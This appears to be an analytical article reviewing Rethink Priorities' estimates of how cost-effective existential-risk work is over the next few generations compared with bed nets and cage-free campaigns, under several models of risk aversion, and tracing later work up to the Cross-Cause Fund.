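Under EDM, reliable projects keep most of their value. At the higher setting, the value of scenario 4 falls only from 2.3 to 2.1, which is still about eight times as good as bed nets. Scenario 7 is about 40 times as good as bed nets and equal to cage-free campaigns under the higher welfare range. For projects that will probably have no effect and may well backfire, such as those in scenarios 1 and 9, the value becomes negative at the higher setting.

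Cage-free campaigns have positive value in every row under both welfare ranges. In the companion report, their value becomes negative only at the highest level of WLU aversion tested, where a small chance of doing great harm outweighs the good done in the vast majority of simulations. The estimate for bed nets hardly changes. These results are stable partly because Duffy assumes that neither programme is likely to do much harm.

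Risk aversion can also change how programmes rank within a cause. The companion report compares bed nets with a campaign for road safety laws that has about a 24% chance of succeeding. They have roughly the same expected value, but low to moderate difference-making aversion at least halves the campaign's value relative to the nets. Among the animal programmes, treating ammonia on shrimp farms scores slightly higher than cage-free campaigns for a risk-neutral donor who accepts the higher welfare ranges. At EDM's higher setting, the ammonia treatment is a tenth as good as the cage-free campaigns, mainly because shrimp may not be sentient.

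Duffy's description of her results does not always match the table. She writes that projects with a 90% chance of a good effect can withstand small to moderate difference-making aversion, but under DMREU, scenario 6 is roughly zero and scenario 7 is about −16 units per $1,000. The result for scenario 7 is especially odd because scenario 4 is slightly positive, and scenario 7 differs from it only in removing more risk.

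The illustrative function gives about −11 for scenario 1 and −450 for scenario 9, close to Duffy's −8 and −500, but +6 for scenario 7. In the reliable scenarios the weighted gains and harms nearly cancel, so a few rare catastrophes in a simulation could determine whether the result is positive or negative. Duffy also reran the model and revised the table a week after publication, so her description may fit the earlier figures. The published figures support the weaker claim that, at this setting, reliable projects roughly break even under DMREU unless they remove implausible amounts of risk.

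Two of her statements about EDM also need correcting. She writes that scenarios 3, 5 and 8 never do ten times as well as bed nets, but at the lower setting scenario 8 scores 2.5 and the nets 1.3, a ratio of about 16. She also writes that scenarios 6 and 7 are the only plausible ones that are more cost-effective than the nets at the higher setting. In the table, scenarios 3, 4, 5 and 8 also beat the nets, so she probably meant ten times more cost-effective.

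### Should it matter who makes the difference?

The harshest results for existential-risk work come from donors' concern about what their own money achieves. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this concern conflicts with pure benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. One of their examples involves a coin toss. With a value of 2 filled in for a small bonus that they leave open, the total value of the world is:

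| Action | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 22 |

A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B adds either nothing or 22. Under the illustrative weighting function, a difference-making donor values B at about 8.9 and chooses A. But A leaves the world with an even chance of 10 or 20, and B leaves it with an even chance of 10 or 22, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. B stochastically dominates A, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some.

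Greaves and colleagues also show that such donors can together produce a worse outcome by each avoiding risk. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Each donor prefers the safe project, so together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives without the harm.

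Ambiguity aversion about one's own impact can lead to the same collective failure. But Greaves and colleagues find that it need not lead anyone to choose a stochastically dominated option, so their case against EDM is weaker than their case against DMREU.

They do not say that difference-making preferences are always wrong. They suggest that many people want meaningful lives, and that a gift that almost certainly changes nothing does not help with that. But they doubt that this reasoning is coherent for donors who hope to find meaning in benevolence, since those donors would be choosing something other than benevolence.

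Clatterbuck later offered two defences of difference-making risk aversion. It might be a useful rule of thumb, because donors usually know more about what their gift will change than about how good the world will be overall. Making a difference might also be valuable in itself, especially for a whole community. She was tentative about both defences, and suspected that the rule of thumb would often fail to produce the best world.

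She also thought that giving to malaria prevention over existential-risk work is probably not stochastically dominated. This seems right, because the best outcome is a world that avoids catastrophe anyway and also has the bed nets. Still, existential-risk work resembles option B in the coin example. It helps when the world would otherwise be at its worst, and a donor who looks only at the difference made ignores that. The negative scores under DMREU and WLU are therefore a weak reason for someone who wants a better world to reject a project that does good on average.

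### Avoiding the worst

In Duffy's table, aversion to the worst states of the world makes existential-risk work less cost-effective relative to the other causes than it is under risk neutrality. Scenario 4 falls from about ten times as good as bed nets to 1.3 times, and scenario 7 from 44 times to about six, while cage-free campaigns lose no value under the higher welfare range. Duffy writes that this attitude makes existential-risk work relatively more cost-effective, which is true of scenarios 7 and 9 if the comparison is with DMREU, where both are negative.

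According to the companion report, helping hens ranks so high because their suffering is probably great enough to weigh heavily in the worst states of the world, so relieving it has extra value.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used Buchak's theory to conclude that a sufficiently risk-averse donor should pay to bring about a painless end to humanity instead of preventing extinction. In his example, humanity has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness and a 1-in-10-million chance of a billion years of misery that is as bad as the happiness is good. For a risk-neutral donor, the happy future outweighs the miserable one by 100 to 1. With *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the chance of the happy future gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million and the chance of the miserable one about 1 in 7 million, so the miserable future counts nearly five times as much.

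This takes only moderate risk aversion. On Duffy's test, someone with an exponent of 1.5 would give up saving 10 people for certain only if the alternative had at least a 4.6% chance of saving 1,000. Duffy's own moderate setting puts that threshold at 5%. At a threshold of 3%, the happy future still outweighs the miserable one by about two to one.

Pettigrew also argued that even risk-neutral donors should favour extinction, because they are choosing for other people, most of whom are risk-averse. One critic replied that someone who wants to maximise total happiness has no reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. Another objected that almost anyone would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a 1-in-10-million danger, and took this as evidence against Buchak's theory. Pettigrew answered that maximising expected value also has consequences few people accept, such as letting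 a million people die to raise the chance of a billion-year future by 1 in 100 trillion. He did not urge anyone to act on his argument and said he did not know what to conclude from it.

His result also depends on what makes a future good. A donor with an exponent of 1.5 would again want to prevent extinction if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, or if the donor's money mostly made the future better instead of making it more likely to exist.

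The common-sense case largely avoids Pettigrew's problem because it counts only the next few generations and assumes that life gets no worse, which rules out the billion years of misery his result depends on. Longtermists who are averse to the worst outcomes cannot dismiss that possibility as easily.

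## Reception and later work

Duffy's post received little direct discussion. It has 120 points and seven comments on the forum, while a broader Rethink Priorities model that came out four days later has 231 points and 93 comments. The most substantial comment on Duffy's post was about meat. One reader found the results table hard to interpret and asked for a ten-word summary. Another proposed a forum tag for "X-risk without longtermism", since quite a few posts now made that kind of argument.

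### Lives saved and animals eaten

People saved by bed nets go on to eat animals, some of which suffer on factory farms. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post estimated that this reduces the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities by 8.72%. The estimate is based on current poultry consumption in the countries where those charities work, plus an allowance for other farmed animals. The commenter thought it could be too high, because farmed animals in poor countries may live better than assumed, or too low, because people there may eat more meat in future. Applying this reduction would lower Duffy's figure for bed nets from 19.1 to 17.4 DALYs averted per $1,000. Bed nets would then rank just below the shrimp ammonia treatment under the lower welfare range, at 18.5, and the rest of her ranking would stay the same.

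The commenter's worldwide estimate matters much more. The commenter estimates that the suffering of all farmed animals is 4.64 times the happiness of all humans. If this is right and the ratio persists, human survival does more harm than good over the next few generations, the period Duffy considers. Preventing extinction would then have negative value over that period, however little it cost.

Duffy avoids this result by giving animals no weight when she values preventing a catastrophe. But a donor who accepts her higher welfare range for hens when judging cage-free campaigns needs a reason to ignore the same hens when judging human survival. The ratio could also change greatly in 150 years. The commenter asked Rethink Priorities to forecast meat consumption and farm conditions, since saving lives looks better in countries where factory farming will soon peak and decline. Effects on wild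 animals might be larger still, but the commenter thought they were harder to assess.

### Malde's review

Jack Malde (2023), posting as JKM, reviewed the whole CURVE sequence in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*. He took Duffy's post to mean that if existential-risk work turns out not to be astronomically valuable in the long run, its supporters may be unable to fall back on the claim that it is still overwhelmingly important for the next few generations. Someone in another forum discussion cited the same post as evidence that existential-risk work is cost-competitive with some of the best alternatives even in the short term. Both readings fit Duffy's results, which put many of the projects in the same broad range as the alternatives but few of them far ahead.

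A commenter on Lifland's post had already guessed that future generations would have to be worth at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one for existential risk to take priority. People alive today would live roughly a fifth of the years of life in Duffy's window, so future people add only about four times the value of the present generation, which is less than the commenter's minimum.

Malde still recommended existential-risk work, "albeit with a bit more trepidation". He prefers risk-neutral expected value to rival theories but is not certain of it, so he maximises expected choiceworthiness. This means giving each theory a probability, scoring every action under each theory, and choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. An enormous score under one theory can then outweigh poor scores under the others.

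Duffy's figures for the next few generations illustrate Malde's method. Scenario 9, a project with large effects that often backfires, is worth about 800 units per $1,000 to a risk-neutral donor and about −500 under her DMREU model. Bed nets are worth about 20 under both. If the two scales are comparable, which is open to dispute, a donor who is at least 40% confident in risk neutrality should choose scenario 9 over bed nets. Cage-free campaigns beat scenario 9 under both theories if the donor accepts the higher welfare range for hens. Malde's method can therefore favor a risky project even when the donor gives some weight to risk aversion, but it does not settle whether that project is better than cage-free campaigns.

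Malde also asked whether some interventions escape the sequence's criticisms by being both persistent and contingent. An intervention is persistent if its effects last, and contingent if nobody else would have made the same change soon afterwards. Preventing extinction does poorly on persistence, because a species that survives this century can still die out in the next.

Advanced AI might create other permanent states. Malde suggested that it matters whether a democracy or a totalitarian state builds it first, because the first builder might be able to fix the values that govern the future. His other example is artificial sentience, which might spread quickly once someone creates it and might outlast humanity. Persuading people beforehand that such minds matter could improve the minds' lives for as long as they exist.

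These possibilities extend far beyond Duffy's window. Making human life 1% better forever would be worth 1.5 years of present-day human welfare over 150 years, but 10,000 years' worth if humanity lasted a million years. Her common-sense case also counts only humans and assumes that quality of life stays close to today's level. Lasting interventions could therefore strengthen the longtermist case without strengthening hers much. Malde conceded that such interventions need speculative assumptions of their own, and that good values would achieve little if extinction soon followed.

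He also suggested that people who give up longtermism could adopt a "medium-termism" that favours economic growth, technological progress or work on climate change. This applies directly to Duffy's comparison, because her window of 120 to 180 years is long enough for all of these to matter. Duffy credits existential-risk projects with benefits throughout the window, but credits health and animal programmes only with their direct effects. If healthier children raise incomes for several generations, for instance, her figure for bed nets is too low.

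### From one comparison to many worldviews

Drawing on the sequence, Rethink Priorities' two chief executives, Davis and Wildeford (2023), said in *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* that the organisation would keep calculating expected value but would also use theories such as REU and WLU. They cited Duffy's finding that corporate campaigns for chickens are never the worst option and rarely have negative value under any of the theories, which makes such campaigns appealing to an organisation that does not know which theory is right.

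Davis and Wildeford thought a person might need to be over 90% confident in one theory, or in a group of theories that imply the same actions, before the rest stopped mattering. They doubted that anyone could justify such confidence, because every theory has serious drawbacks. Under pure expected value, the best choice can be to spend everything on projects that will almost certainly fail. Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero avoids that, but then a slight increase in probability can move an outcome from being ignored to dominating the decision. They also rejected the idea that expected value should prevail simply because it produces the largest numbers, which is roughly how Malde's method works in practice. Their rule of thumb was to spread resources across several reasonable approaches.

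Rethink Priorities' broader cross-cause cost-effectiveness model of November 2023 was an early attempt to use software to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk (Rethink Priorities, 2023). In the model, the most promising animal programmes had much higher expected value than the leading global health programmes, with somewhat more uncertainty. Much of the expected value, even for fairly simple projects, came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs.

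Forum users objected that the model's assumptions about existential risk were too conservative and that it confused existential risk with extinction. The team replied that the model did distinguish extinction from smaller catastrophes, but that they had not tried to model changes in humanity's long-run course or outcomes as bad as extinction in which people survive. Another user pointed out that extending the model beyond its limit of 3023 would make the comparison less fair, because the model left out the long-run effects of health programmes. That limit does not affect Duffy's estimate, which covers 150 years, but the missing outcomes are relevant to it because some of them could ruin the lives of people in that period.

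### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other charitable funds working on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The fund's model draws on the CURVE sequence. Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution came to more than $700,000.

The model starts with a range of possible results for each fund, taken from thousands to millions of simulations. It scores those results under several "worldviews", each a set of assumptions about morality, risk and the future. It then allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as the fund receives more money. The model therefore includes three things that Duffy had listed as future work: diminishing returns, portfolios that mix several causes, and the timing of benefits.

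Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* divides the future into six periods: years 0–4, 5–9, 10–19, 20–99, 100–499, and 500 onwards. In every worldview, each period has two weights between 0 and 1. One allows for effects that fade or a future that is smaller than expected, and the other for cluelessness, the worry that nobody can tell whether distant effects are good or bad. Some worldviews exclude effects after roughly 100 years. Someone who shared Duffy's outlook could count the first four periods in full and ignore everything from year 500. A 150-year window covers 50 of the 400 years in the fifth period, so that period would get a weight of about one eighth if its benefits were spread evenly.

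The model also separates years of life saved from years "enabled", meaning those lived by people born later. Duffy gives both full weight. If a donor gave enabled years no weight, the calculation would be similar to Gregory Lewis's, which counts only people already alive.

Each worldview also has its own attitude to risk, either neutral or averse. One sceptical setting gives less and less weight to results above the 97.5th percentile, which disadvantages funds that get much of their value from a few very large successes. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that a different threshold would give different results. The model also treats all diminishing returns alike, whether they arise because extra money makes success less likely or because it makes a backfire more likely, although Duffy's results suggest that risk-averse donors should care about the difference.

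According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, views about animals' moral weight, risk and cluelessness affect the allocation at least as much as cost-effectiveness does. Animal welfare gets a relatively large share because animals are so numerous, some programmes help them cheaply, and the effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Concern for future people is one reason it doesn't receive the whole allocation. The model still leaves out indirect effects, such as the meat eaten by people whose lives a charity saves.

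Citing a chatbot's ranking of the researchers' past work, one critic complained that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, and that nobody on it seemed to have a special interest in global health. Marcus Davis replied that the project's leader had begun her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and that publishing the assumptions let critics identify specific errors. The critic's broader worry is still reasonable, because both the team's model and Duffy's have so many subjective inputs that they can lean one way without containing any single obvious mistake.

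### If catastrophe is near

Short timelines to an AI catastrophe affect both sides of Duffy's comparison. Suppose a bed net saves a child who would then live another 60 years, but there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now. The child's expected gain falls from 60 years to 55. If the chance is 50%, the gain falls to 35 years, and Duffy's figure for bed nets drops from 19 to about 11 DALYs per $1,000.

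Preventing a catastrophe in year ten also saves almost all of her window, whereas preventing one at a random time saves about half. Together, these effects make existential-risk work about three times as good relative to bed nets as it would be if the danger were spread evenly over 150 years. However, they don't show that the work succeeds, since a project that needs 15 years to have any effect can't prevent a catastrophe in year ten.

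The Cross-Cause Fund's first version cut the scores of all funds outside AI safety by each worldview's probability of a near-term AI catastrophe, so a 30% probability meant a 30% cut. This is a reasonable approximation for bed nets, whose benefits last for decades, but it cuts too much from programmes that do most of their good within a few years. The later version models the chance of extinction separately from AI's other effects, which could help a programme by speeding up research or make it pointless.

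A forum commenter argued that existential-risk work easily beats GiveWell's charities even if only people alive today count. To make the case with a deliberately unfavourable price, the commenter assumed that a project as expensive as the Manhattan Project, about $26 billion in today's money, would reduce existential risk by just one percentage point. That would save 80 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, at $325 each. In Duffy's model, the same project removes 3.8 basis points of risk per $1 billion and averts about 450 DALYs per $1,000. This makes it more than 20 times as cost-effective as bed nets but less than half as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns under the higher welfare range. Counting only the years that people now alive would lose, it is still about five times as cost-effective as the nets. However, the price is an assumption, and the cost of building the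 atomic bomb does not show how much AI risk the same sum would remove.

Vasco Grilo's estimate of the risk leads to the opposite conclusion. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, he criticises multiplying a reduction in near-term risk by the enormous expected value of the whole future. He thinks the effects of an intervention fade to almost nothing within a few centuries. That argument has little effect on Duffy's estimate, which counts only the next few generations, but his figure for the risk has a large one. He puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at around one in 10 million. At that rate, the total risk over 150 years is 0.015 basis points. Even if $1 billion eliminated all of it, the spending would avert fewer than 2 DALYs per $1,000, less than a tenth of what bed nets achieve.

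Grilo's estimate is many orders of magnitude below the 10% that 80,000 Hours gave for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, though the two figures measure different things. Someone arguing with Grilo on the forum thought most existential risk came from AI systems or dictators taking permanent control, which need not kill everyone. For a longtermist, such a takeover could be nearly as bad as extinction. In Duffy's common-sense case, it matters only to the extent that it kills people in the next few generations or makes their lives worse, so a high estimate of existential risk does not necessarily imply a large loss of the years of life she counts.

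More recent economic work supports large public spending but doesn't settle what a donor should do. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, as MacAskill's calculation does. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight. A conference version, *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, puts average optimal spending above 8% of GDP, but finds cases where a country should spend nothing, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

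Jones's percentages are what a society should be willing to pay under given assumptions about how well spending works. They are not evidence of how much risk a grant to an AI safety group removes, and no estimate from 2025 or 2026 discussed here is solid evidence of that either. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* describes an attempt to collect such figures from longtermist charities and warns that their estimates of their own work are likely to be biased. The Cross-Cause Fund relies on expert judgement. Rethink Priorities lists among the model's uncertain inputs how extinction risk is divided between AI, biological and nuclear threats, and how much specific projects can reduce it. Small changes in that division can shift a significant part of the fund's allocation.
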